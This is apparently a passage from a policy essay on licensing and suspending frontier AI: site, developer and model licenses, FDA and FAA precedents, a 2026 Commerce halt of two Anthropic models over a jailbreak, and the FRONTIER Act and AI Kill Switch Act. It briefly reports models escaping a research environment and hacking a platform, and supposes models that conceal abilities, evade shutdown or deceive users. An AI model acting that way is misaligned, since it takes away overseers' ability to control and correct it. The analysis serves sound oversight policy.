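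The bill would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections for workers, the environment and AI safety. If no country had passed such laws, the ban would initially apply to the whole world, which would make it much stricter than the November rule.

### Shared buildings

Licensing a whole building can affect people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The hospital group at Site B would not want an inspector looking through its records because of D's model. The license could instead attach conditions to D's share of the chips. BIS already separates customers this way. Its November threshold depends on the computing a site provides to restricted companies, not on the site's total size. If Site B has as many chips as Site A, D's 40% share is 40,000 chips, which could complete a 10^26 run in 72 days, so the license should cover that part of the building.

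Separating kinds of computing is harder. The same chips can train a language model, serve one to customers, simulate the weather or recommend videos. A power threshold like the one in the Moratorium Act could cover a liquid-cooled scientific supercomputer that does no AI work. An agency could exempt some uses, as BIS did with recommender systems, but someone would have to check that operators were telling the truth about how they used their chips.

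The operator doesn't need to read its customers' data to do much of this. It knows how many chips each customer has reserved and for how long, how much power the chips draw and how heavily they communicate with each other. A run that keeps 40,000 chips busy together for ten weeks looks very different from a service whose traffic rises in the morning and falls at night. These records won't show what a model can do, and they won't always show what a customer is training. But an agency could use them to decide whom to ask, which is roughly what Microsoft meant when it suggested reporting large uses of computing for further investigation.

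### Sites in other countries

A national licensing law would give developers a reason to build elsewhere. The United States has unusual power to respond because so many of the best AI chips are American designs. Under the 2024 program, it could ask a foreign operator for inspections, customer lists and government assurances in exchange for chips. BIS also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and may restrict their chip imports or their exports to the United States.

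But these powers don't reach a data center in China that uses Chinese chips. They also depend on other governments accepting American inspectors, which those governments may resent. The diffusion rule angered allies as well as chip companies, and the Trump administration abandoned it before it took effect. If countries shared a security standard, inspected their own sites and recognized each other's licenses, the system would be easier to sustain than one that Washington could change every few months.

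D could also train abroad while keeping its headquarters and customers in the United States. A domestic law could cover that by forbidding American developers from training large models at unlicensed sites anywhere. Microsoft's proposal to require developers to "know the cloud" they use would have a similar effect.

### Runs that use several sites

A site threshold depends on one site doing the whole training run. But Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers, and Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had linked large sites in Wisconsin and Georgia for AI training. These projects are still visible because they use very large buildings and dedicated fiber-optic connections, but each site may do only part of the work.

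The usual answer is to count connected sites together. The November export rule adds up computing across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources and balance their workloads as one. The Moratorium Act similarly covers "connected facilities". An AI license could use the same approach and require the developer to name every site in its plan. It is hard to decide how close a connection has to be, since almost every data center is connected to the internet. A rule based on whether the sites work on the same training run would be more precise than one based on physical connections, but an inspector would have to rely more on the operators' records.

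Training among many small, independently owned sites over the ordinary internet would be a more serious problem, because no single operator might be large enough to need a license. So far, this kind of training is far behind the frontier. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest such runs used about a thousand times less computing than the largest conventional ones. One of the biggest reported since then, Covenant-72B in March 2026, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

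6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations,

which is about a two-hundredth of California's threshold and a six-hundredth of M's training compute.

The gap has been shrinking. Epoch AI found that the computing used in these projects had grown about twentyfold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, the two would meet in about five years. This estimate is rough, and growth from a tiny starting point is much easier than growth near the frontier. Still, a legislature that licenses data centers should expect to review the site threshold regularly and should not make it the only rule for large runs.

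### Checking customers instead

A lighter approach is to let data centers operate without a license but require them to know who their large customers are. Banks have a similar duty. To detect money laundering, they must verify a customer's identity, estimate how risky the customer is and watch for suspicious transactions. In 2023, the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar rules for companies that rent out large amounts of AI computing.

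In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs by them. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. The export rules on China now contain a narrower duty. Under conditions published in January in the Federal Register (2026), a buyer of certain chips must screen its remote users to prevent unauthorized access.

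For D and Site B, this could be simple. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours.

The owner of Site B already counts chip-hours to bill its customers. The law could require it to verify any customer that uses more than 7 million chip-hours in a year, a tenth of what a full run needs, and to notify the agency when a customer reserves enough for a full run. At $2 per chip-hour, only customers spending more than $14 million a year would need to be verified, so the hospital group and most startups would notice no difference. A customer could divide its work among several providers, so the agency would need to combine their reports.

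Customer checks would cost much less than licensing and wouldn't delay anyone's training. They would also give the agency less power. The owner of Site B would have to report D, but would not have to meet security standards or prove that it could shut down D's run safely. Customer checks also don't work when a developer owns its data center. D is the only customer at Site A, so it would be checking itself. For sites like that, the law would have to require the developer to report its own large runs, with inspections of power and chip records to catch unreported runs.

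## Licensing several of them at once

A legislature could license several of these at once, because each license covers something the others miss. A data-center license can expose an unreported training run, and a training permit can stop a run before there are any weights to steal. A model license lets the agency rely on tests of the finished model instead of a forecast, and a developer license covers security across the company.

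Suppose someone steals a saved copy of D's new model from Site B halfway through training. If the law requires a license only for release, D has broken no licensing rule, and the agency has no application to refuse. Smith similarly argues against regulating deployment alone, because a competing country could steal a frontier model trained on a poorly secured computing cluster.

Requiring all four kinds of license would be excessive. D would hold six licenses: one for the company, one for the half-finished run, three for its sets of weights and one for Site A. The owner of Site B would hold a seventh. The main proposals for combined licensing use three stages instead.

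### Two ways to divide the work

Under Smith's 2024 sketch, Microsoft would hold a license for the data center, and OpenAI would hold separate licenses to train and to deploy. The agency could then set different conditions at each stage, such as secure facilities and hardware, regular tests for dangerous abilities during training, and monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs after release. OpenAI would depend partly on Microsoft's license, since it would need an approved data center to train in.

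Smith also considers simpler arrangements. A developer could get a single license before starting work, with conditions that continued through training and release. Or it could need a license only to deploy a model, and have to show when it applied that it had trained the model safely. The second option would mean less paperwork, but a developer that never released its model would never have to show that the training was safe. A review after training would also come too late to prevent a theft during training.

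*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* divides the government's work into three parts: tracking and licensing the hardware used to make frontier systems, tracking and licensing their creation, and licensing their proliferation. The hardware includes critical components such as chips, as well as the data centers in Smith's example. Tracking is a useful addition to licensing because an agency that knows where the chips are can work out where a large training run could take place.

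The memorandum concludes that the president could not build the whole system under existing laws. Export controls, for example, generally don't cover software that its owner has published, so they would do little to stop D from publishing M's weights.

### What S. 5616 would have licensed

In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which would have put models, chips and rented computing under one office in the Commerce Department. The bill expired two weeks later, when that Congress ended. It set requirements at three stages, but the office could have refused permission at only one of them.

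| Activity | What the bill required | Could the office forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a data center with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second | Report its location and owner | No |
| Selling advanced chips or renting out computing | Check the identity of foreign customers, and report those that might threaten national security | No |
| Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Follow standards for security and testing, and report on compliance | No |
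| Using a model internally | No separate requirement | No |
| Deploying a model outside the company | Test it with the office's evaluation, and notify the office | Yes |

The bill created no licenses in the strict sense, and its deployment rule was closest to what Biber and Ruhl call a general permit, since a developer could deploy a model unless the office objected. The office could choose whether to review a model and had 90 days to complete any review. It could then prohibit deployment if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison.

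The bill did not require developers to wait for the review. D would have had to test M and notify the office, but could apparently have released M the next day unless the Secretary had set timelines by regulation, as the bill allowed. The bill also did not explicitly give the office power to halt a model after its release.

The bill's drafting also left it unclear whether the security standards applied during training. They applied to developers of "covered" models, and the bill covered a model only if it was accessible to users in the United States, which a half-trained model arguably isn't. The sponsors clearly meant to include training, because they defined a developer as someone who had taken steps to start a training run, but D's lawyers could have argued that the bill's wording didn't cover it.

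There is a reasonable case for requiring only reports on hardware and reserving license refusals for models. The office would have had the most evidence about a model just before its release, and data-center owners would have had very little to do. Site A would have met the speed threshold exactly, so D would have reported its address and its owner's name. But the office could not have suspended D's permission to run Site A, because D would never have needed permission.

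### Why biologics needed two licenses

The best test of linked licenses comes from biologics, medicines such as vaccines, blood products and antibodies that are made from living things. For decades, American manufacturers needed one license for the product and another for the establishment that made it. The FDA merged the two in the 1990s.

Licensing of biological products began after a disaster in 1901. The St. Louis health department was making diphtheria antitoxin from the blood of horses, and one of the horses developed tetanus. The department released that horse's serum under an earlier date, without the usual test on guinea pigs, and 13 children died. The next year, Congress passed a law that required a license for each establishment making such products. From 1903, according to the FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products*, manufacturers had to renew their licenses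 every year and undergo inspections.

Licensing establishments worked poorly when a product was clean but useless. The Public Health Service, which then ran the program, at first believed it could not refuse a license on the ground that a product didn't work. A well-run laboratory could therefore have sold a worthless serum with a federal license number on the label. To avoid this, the Service read the law narrowly and licensed as few kinds of product as it could. According to the FDA, a 1944 law required licenses for both the products and the establishments.

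The product review examined whether the medicine was safe, pure and potent. The establishment review examined whether the manufacturer could keep making it that way, which mattered because tests on a finished batch could miss contamination.

### What the duplication cost

By the 1990s, the FDA was regulating similar products differently. The agency's *Well-Characterized Biotechnology Products* (1996) explains that one part of the FDA regulated genetically engineered insulin as a drug, which required one application, while another regulated similar products such as interferon as biologics, which required two. If a biologics company hired outside plants for significant manufacturing steps, each plant also needed its own license.

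Small changes could produce a lot of paperwork. The FDA's *Biological Products Regulated Under Section 351 of the Public Health Service Act* (1999) gives the example of a company that changed how it irradiated four blood products at three sites. It had to file

4 products × 3 sites = 12 supplements.

After the merger it could file one, with data for every product and site.

Industry had pressed hard for the change. BioWorld (1995), a trade publication, listed establishment applications among the industry's fundamental problems with the FDA. The FDA's announcement (1995) included an industry estimate that a wider package of reforms would cut months from drug development and save companies millions of dollars. For the merger itself, the agency expected the paperwork for a license application to fall by only about 10%, with each application still taking about 1,600 hours to prepare. Companies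 still had to prove that the product and the plant were good enough, which was evidently most of the work.

### What the FDA kept

In May 1996, in the first of two steps, the FDA dropped the separate establishment application for monoclonal antibodies and three other kinds of biotechnology product. The FDA's *Elimination of Establishment License Application* (1996) explains that tests of these finished products had become good enough to make the separate application unnecessary. The old system stayed in place for vaccines and blood products because vaccines go to healthy people, which makes safety critical, and tests of a finished blood product might not detect an infection.

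Congress wrote the single license into law in 1997, and the 1999 rule extended it to all biologics, including vaccines and blood. The agency kept its standards for the plant and still inspected it before approval, but inspectors now reviewed much of the old establishment paperwork on site. How much information a company had to submit about the plant depended on the product. The U.S. Code still requires a manufacturer to prove that the product is safe, pure and potent and that the facility meets standards.

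The FDA also argued that the old law had never required two licenses, and that the law's purpose was to license whoever was responsible for the product and its manufacture. The merger therefore changed the number of documents much more than it changed what a company had to prove.

### How far the lesson carries to AI

The lesson applies well to the licenses that D alone would hold. D is responsible for its security practices, its training runs and its finished models, so an agency could cover all three in one license without leaving out any responsible party. Separate licenses would recreate the problem of the 12 supplements. If D changed a filter used by its three current products at two sites, it might have to file six times.

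The FDA precedent applies less well to data centers. The FDA first dropped the separate application for a manufacturing facility where it could test the finished product thoroughly. No test of a model can show whether someone has stolen it, because theft leaves the weights unchanged. AI is closer to blood products, which still needed the separate application in 1996, so an agency has to inspect the data center as well as the model.

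That inspection might not need its own license. The FDA lets a company take responsibility for plants it doesn't own, while the agency's manufacturing rules still bind those plants directly. D could likewise answer for Site B under a single license. But a good reason to license the site separately is that another customer could secretly train a model there. No license applicant would answer for that run, and the site's owner might be the only one in a position to notice it.

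### Conflicts between linked licenses

The US Department of Agriculture still requires both kinds of license for animal vaccines and similar products. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses required*, a manufacturer must hold an establishment license and at least one product license, and the department will not issue an establishment license without a product license. These rules and the FDA's reforms suggest ways to draft AI licensing rules that address three likely problems.

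**Two holders can blame each other.** If someone steals M from Site B, D might blame the site owner's network, and the owner might blame an engineer at D who lost a password. The law should assign each duty to a named holder. D would be responsible for the weights wherever it kept them, and the owner for its building, network and staff. Both would have to report a suspected theft within 24 hours, even if they had not yet settled who was at fault. Their contract could decide who paid for the damage, but it could not release either from its duties to the agency.

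**The agency might suspend one license while the other stays valid.** Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension or revocation*, the department can suspend either an establishment license or a product license, without a hearing if public health or safety requires it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *U.S. Veterinary Biological Product License* makes each product license "supplementary to" a named establishment license. An AI law could use a similar link. A developer license might contain this condition:

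- "This license authorizes training and operation only at a site whose license is in force."

If the agency suspended Site B's license, D would have to stop using Site B but could continue at Site A. The link should not make Site B's license depend on D's, because that would punish the site's owner for its tenant's conduct. Each suspension order should state what the other holder must do, such as stopping a run but preserving the latest saved copy.

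**Reviews can repeat each other.** The agency would examine D's security when it reviewed the company and again when it reviewed Site A. In 1996, the FDA let applicants refer to facility information already on file, but warned that this might not be appropriate once the information was out of date. An AI law could require the agency to accept its own earlier finding for a year unless the facts had changed. It could also let a developer file one notice for a change that affected several products or sites. Both rules are easier to operate if one agency issues all the licenses, which is a strength of S. 5616's design.

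### Example – two licenses for D

A workable scheme would have a developer license and a site license. The developer license would include two lists, one of approved training runs and one of approved models. The developer would apply to add an entry to a list instead of applying for a new license each time.

| License | Holder | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Developer license | D | D's security, staff and reporting; the half-finished run, with its test points; M's two products and the smaller derivative |
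| Site license for Site A | D | The building, its network, and its records of chips and power |
| Site license for Site B | The owner | The same, for all the chips that customers could use for a large run, including the 40% that D rents |

The agency could remove one entry from a list and leave the rest of the license in force. Similarly, under the 1999 biologics rule, when one license covers several blood products, the FDA can approve the sites and products that comply and exclude the others.

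The two licenses would interact when D booked computing for a large run. The agency would give each approved run a number, and a licensed site could not host a run above the threshold without one. The owner of Site B could check the number with the agency without learning anything about the model. At Site A, which D owns, the agency itself would have to compare power and chip records with the list of approved runs.

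Smith warns that overly complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few companies. Under this scheme, D's smaller rival E could rent computing at Site B under the owner's license, so it would not need its own site license. E might still need a developer license, depending on what triggers that requirement.

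## Which license can be suspended without stopping too much or too little

Suppose an agency can remove a single run or model from D's developer license. It still has to choose the right entry, and removing it has to make people safer. A suspension is clean if it passes five tests:

- It stops the hazard.
- It spares activities that are safe.
- It takes effect quickly.
- People outside the company can check that it has taken effect.
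- The company can regain its permission by meeting conditions that the agency has stated.

Few suspension orders pass all five tests. Stopping everything a company does is easy to check and will usually stop the hazard, but it also harms customers who were never at risk. A narrow order spares them, but inspectors may struggle to tell whether the company is obeying it. Aviation and nuclear regulators have faced this choice several times.

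### Two aircraft and a power plant

On May 25, 1979, an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine during takeoff from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. The FAA first ordered inspections, which found damage in other DC-10s. On June 6 it suspended the aircraft's type certificate by emergency order. All 138 DC-10s in the American fleet stopped flying, because each plane's certificate depends on the design being approved. The FAA lifted the suspension on July 13, after 37 days.

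The FAA's grounding order was quick and easy to check, but it was broad. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that American Airlines mechanics had cracked the structure that held the engine to the wing when they used a forklift to remove both in one piece. The order also grounded planes that nobody had maintained this way. The FAA still had some reason to suspend the design, because the Board found that the attachment was too vulnerable to this kind of damage.

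The suspension did not cover planes registered abroad, so the FAA barred those from American airspace with a separate rule. European authorities let their DC-10s fly again in June, while the American ones were still grounded. In 1981 a federal appeals court held in *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* that the FAA should have honored the foreign certificates.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX but left its type certificate in force. On March 13, 2019, three days after the second fatal crash, it issued an emergency order that barred US airlines from flying the two MAX models then in service and barred anyone from flying them in US territory. Boeing kept building the planes until January 2020, and airlines could get permission to fly empty ones to storage.

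The order grounded the MAX without suspending the certificate it shares with earlier 737s, which would have grounded thousands of older planes too. The order was weaker on the conditions for returning the plane to service, because nobody yet knew what Boeing had to fix. The FAA rescinded it 20 months later, on November 18, 2020, and required new flight-control software, wiring changes and a test flight for each plane.

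At Peach Bottom, the NRC objected to the operators' conduct, not the plant's design. Its order of March 31, 1987 required Philadelphia Electric to shut down one reactor and keep the other, already down for refueling, out of service. The company had to change its management and retrain its operators before the NRC would let it restart the reactors. One reactor restarted in April 1989 and the other late that year. The order did not affect Limerick, the company's other nuclear plant.

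Philadelphia Electric kept its license to possess the plant, along with the duty to cool and guard the fuel. An AI agency would also need to distinguish possessing a model from operating it, because an order for D to stop all work on M would stop the people who protect M's weights.

None of these orders stopped a whole company. The MAX and Peach Bottom orders each stopped an activity and left the rest of the license in force. An AI law should also let an agency suspend part of a license. If the agency can only suspend all of it, it may have to choose between stopping too much and doing nothing.

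### Eighteen days without Fable

The Commerce Department's halt of two Anthropic models took only hours. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, and disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 late that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

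The directive barred access by foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not bar Americans, but Anthropic argued that the directive's scope forced it to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Screening users by nationality would have been very difficult. Greenberg Traurig points out that many people use a model indirectly, through a sales platform, a coding tool or an automated agent that sends requests on their behalf. Anthropic might know which company was paying for those requests without knowing which of its employees had caused them.

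The models came back in stages:

1. In late June, the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
2. On June 30, 18 days after the directive, Commerce lifted the controls on both models.
3. On July 1, Anthropic made Fable available again worldwide.

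In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also said it would give the government new frontier models to test before release, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards.

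The two sides disagreed about whether the halt was justified. Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way to jailbreak Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique worked only in one narrow case and would get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

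Kahn reported that some observers saw the directive as punishment, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Others thought the company had invited the directive by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly. The technical dispute is hard to settle from outside because the directive gave no specific details of the government's concern.

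Commerce's restriction stopped too much mainly because of its condition about users' nationality. Anthropic couldn't apply that condition, so it had to shut out people whom Commerce had not meant to restrict. The choice to name two models caused little of the excess, since it left the rest of Anthropic's business alone and customers had something to switch to. Nationality was also a poor guide to the risk. If Anthropic had managed to screen its users, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, while a Canadian nurse who used Fable to write letters would have lost access.

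The suspension covered slightly too much, however. Mythos's vetted users already worked without some of Fable's safeguards, so a flaw in those safeguards changed little for them. The government could argue that the ability it feared was in the weights the two models share, but it restored access to Mythos first, for a list of named organizations. Anthropic could check users against such a list, and Commerce could have used one from the start, on June 12.

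The halt also did badly on conditions for return. Anthropic learned what would satisfy the government by negotiating with it.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model without creating a license for it. The Secretary could issue an emergency order if a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the bill lists, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control.

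For D, the longest timetable would be:

- **Day 0.** A provisional order takes effect when D receives it. The Secretary must first give D notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent.
- **Day 10.** D's time to apply for a hearing runs out.
- **Day 40.** The Secretary must have held the hearing and ruled. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
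- **Day 45.** The provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one.
- **Day 135.** A final order issued on day 45 lapses after its 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on current facts.

D can shorten this by applying early, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the ruling. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

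The bill handles the lifting of orders well. Each order must state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the risk. D can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. If D has met the stated criteria, the Secretary must lift the order.

Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. D could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise. The June halt lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended without any judge considering the evidence. Late court review may be acceptable for the sake of speed, since D would at least get a hearing, but the Secretary would run that hearing and rule on the Secretary's own order. It would be better to have an independent hearing officer with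 the power to lift the order.

The bill would also let the Secretary limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, or to cases where a specified safeguard is missing. If one of D's products had a faulty filter, Commerce could forbid D to sell M without a working filter and leave the other product on sale.

The same provision would allow another ban on foreign nationals, because an order can apply to "categories of persons". The bill could prevent a repeat of June by limiting conditions about users to those the developer can check before the order's compliance deadline.

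Another provision bars federal officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model by any other means on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have stopped the June directive. Commerce could still have used export controls by citing a lesser threat to national security, which would have been easier to justify than a finding about 50 deaths.

Outside checking is the weakest part. Penalties run up to $10 million per violation per day, more than twice D's average daily revenue last year, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. But the emergency section gives Commerce no inspectors to check whether D's staff are still using a suspended model internally. A very large developer would have a verification organization with access to its systems, while D, in the middle tier, would have an annual audit instead.

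According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's November revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. In December, Hashim and colleagues wrote that the revised bill, like its two rivals, would let the government block dangerous models. Neither account gives the length of the revised bill's orders, so the 45- and 90-day limits are those of the July text. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, well before most of the bill's other measures.

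States may want the same power. A report commissioned by California's governor and released on November 18 calls for giving the state the power to issue emergency shutdown orders. The FRONTIER Act's rule against other kinds of restriction binds only federal officials, so D might satisfy Commerce and still be unable to operate in California, unless the two governments agreed to accept the same fix.

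### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a separate House bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

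It would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI, and generally models that took at least $100 million worth of computing to develop. Possible grounds for an order include:

- a model concealing its abilities or trying to evade a shutdown order;
- conduct that leads to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- loss of control over a model.

These thresholds for harm are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the second ground describes harm that has already happened, while the FRONTIER Act addresses imminent harm. The other two grounds could apply earlier, but they concern the model's own behavior, so a jailbreak by a human user would fit them less easily. The maximum penalty is $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's.

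The bill's best idea is to make companies build the means to shut down, throttle or suspend their models before anyone orders them to use it. A suspension can take legal effect at once, but it does little if engineers need a week to find every service that depends on the model. Throttling is useful only against some hazards. Cutting M's output by 90% would greatly reduce a mass fraud campaign, but it wouldn't help much if a single answer could tell someone how to make a weapon.

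M took about $420 million worth of computing, and D's revenue was $1.5 billion last year, so the bill would cover D if at least a third of that revenue came from AI. E's model meets the $100 million test, but E's revenue is far too low for the bill to cover it. The model is also just below the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, so neither bill would let the government suspend it, even if it had the same fault as M.

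The idea has some Republican support beyond Moran. In October, Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

### Example – suspending D's licenses

Suppose D's half-finished training run fills Site A, and D serves all its customers from the 40,000 chips it rents at Site B. Suppose also that each license covers everything D does with the thing it attaches to, including internal use. The agency suspends one license at a time.

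| License suspended | Who loses service | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Model license for M's weights | Customers of both M products, and D's staff who use M | The training run and, if it has its own license, the smaller derivative |
| Model license for one M product | Customers of that product | The other product, the derivative and the run |
| Developer license | All of D's customers, and D's staff | Site B's other tenants, and other people's copies of the older model |
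| Training permit | No customers | All of D's products |
| Site A's license | No customers, but the run stops | All of D's products |
| Site B's license | D's customers, the hospital group and the other tenants | The run at Site A |

Suspending the **model license** works best when the fault is in M or its safeguards. If a filter has failed in one product, the agency should suspend only that product, which it can do only if the license lists the products separately. If M itself has started deceiving its users, both products should stop. An inspector can check most of the suspension by sending requests to D's service, but this won't reveal whether D's staff are still using M.

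Whether to suspend the derivative is harder to decide. D made it by compressing M, so it may have the same fault, and an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover it unless the order said otherwise. A failure in M's filter is no reason to suspend a derivative that has a different filter. But if M itself is deceptive, the derivative should stay off until someone has tested it.

Suspending D's developer license because one filter failed would stop far too much. Suspension makes more sense when D has lost control of its security, but even then it may do little about the hazard. Turning off the service does not protect M's weights from theft, because the file is still on D's disks.

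A partial suspension would work better. The agency could stop D from training or releasing anything new, make it move its weights to more secure storage, and let existing services continue while D fixed the problem. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Florida is seeking something similar in court, where it wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. On its face, that would restrict future work without cutting off users of OpenAI's current models.

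Suspending the training permit disrupts users least, as with a clinical hold on a drug trial that is still recruiting. It is the right license to suspend if the half-finished model shows dangerous abilities, but suspending it does nothing about a fault in M. The permit must also cover use of the saved copies, or D could stop training and immediately use the latest copy for its own research.

**Site license.** Stopping a site is easy to check. D's chips at Site B account for about 56 megawatts of power, so an inspector reading the meter would notice if they stopped working. But the hazard can move. M's weights take up three terabytes, and over a connection of 10 gigabits per second D could copy them to Site A in

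(3 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 2,400 seconds,

or 40 minutes. D could then give its customers 40,000 of Site A's chips. Its training run would slow down, and the remaining half would take nearly five months instead of three, but M would be back in service with the same fault.

A site suspension therefore suits a fault in the site, such as a network that intruders have entered. Even then, the order for Site B should name the part of the building at risk. The hospital group should lose its servers only if the intruders can reach them.

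### When too many people depend on the developer

Customers could bear the aviation and nuclear suspensions partly because they had alternatives. Airlines had other planes, and other power plants supplied Peach Bottom's customers. A large AI developer may be much harder to replace. Anthropic said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and many businesses had built it into their own software.

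Switching to another model takes work. Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers to find every system that could call the suspended models, including systems that automatically adopt the latest model. It also warned that a substitute might need review under a customer's data rules, contracts or industry regulations. A hospital that had tested M for summarizing patient records couldn't safely replace it with an untested model overnight.

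An agency that knows this may hesitate to suspend D at all. The more people relied on D, the safer it would then be from suspension, and it might see little reason to help customers prepare for an interruption. Bank regulators face a similar problem, but they can close a failing bank and still protect its customers. They closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023, and depositors could get their money on Monday. If D's managers were the problem, an AI agency could appoint an administrator to keep D's services running. That would not help if the problem were M, because the administrator would be running the same dangerous model.

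D therefore needs a backup model. Its license could require it to keep an older approved model ready, with enough chips to serve hospitals, emergency services and other critical customers. The June halt was less disruptive because Opus 4.8 stayed available. The smaller derivative of M is a poor backup if a fault in M could lead the agency to suspend both. D should instead keep a model that it trained separately, and test the switch by moving a small share of its traffic to that model for an hour or two each year.

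The agency could also exempt critical customers, such as hospitals, from a suspension. That would be reasonable if the danger came from criminals misusing M, since a hospital can control who uses its systems. But if M had begun hacking computers on its own, a hospital would be one of the worst places to leave it running.

Users abroad have less say in these decisions. After the June halt, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over American models a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI, Sobhan reported. By late July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to counter such talk, according to a Reuters report cited by Politico. Foreign governments would have more reason to trust American models if a suspension order had to state its grounds and the conditions for lifting it, and if foreign hospitals got the same fallback service as American ones.

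## Which licenses still work after a model has been copied

A developer can obey a suspension order only for the copies of a model that it controls. If someone else has the weights, the agency must also find that person and have legal grounds to order them to stop. The 18-day halt of Fable and Mythos worked partly because Anthropic had never published their weights.

### An aircraft and a file

A type certificate controls a whole fleet because aircraft are easy to find and hard to replace. A new airliner costs tens of millions of dollars. It needs its own airworthiness certificate, a visible registration mark, runways, spare parts and licensed pilots. When the FAA grounded the DC-10 in 1979, no American airline could have kept flying its DC-10s in secret.

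A copy of M's weights needs none of these, and making one costs almost nothing. M has 1.5 trillion parameters. A user can usually store each in 4 bits instead of 16, with a small loss of quality, so the file takes up

(1.5 × 10^12 × 4 bits) ÷ 8 bits per byte = 7.5 × 10^11 bytes, or 750 gigabytes.

A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has 1,536 gigabytes of memory. M would fill about half of it and leave the rest for the text it was working on. D trained M on 100,000 chips, or 12,500 times as many. The server costs $16 an hour to rent at $2 per chip-hour. It could download M in 100 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

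Some real models are larger. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, it would take up 1.4 terabytes and barely fit on the same server. Models small enough for consumer graphics chips catch up with the frontier within a year or less, according to a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models*.

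Serving the public takes far more hardware. At two operations per parameter, M needs 3 × 10^12 to generate each token. If the server's chips are as fast as those at Site A, they produce

(8 × 4 × 10^14) ÷ (3 × 10^12) ≈ 1,070 tokens per second,

or about 92 million a day. That is enough for 9,200 people who each use 10,000 tokens a day. Ten million such people would need about 8,700 chips, and probably more, since chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train. Those chips may be hard to rent, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

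A government could therefore find a large public service that used a copy of M, but it would have almost no way to detect a criminal group running a copy on one server in an office.

### Open release

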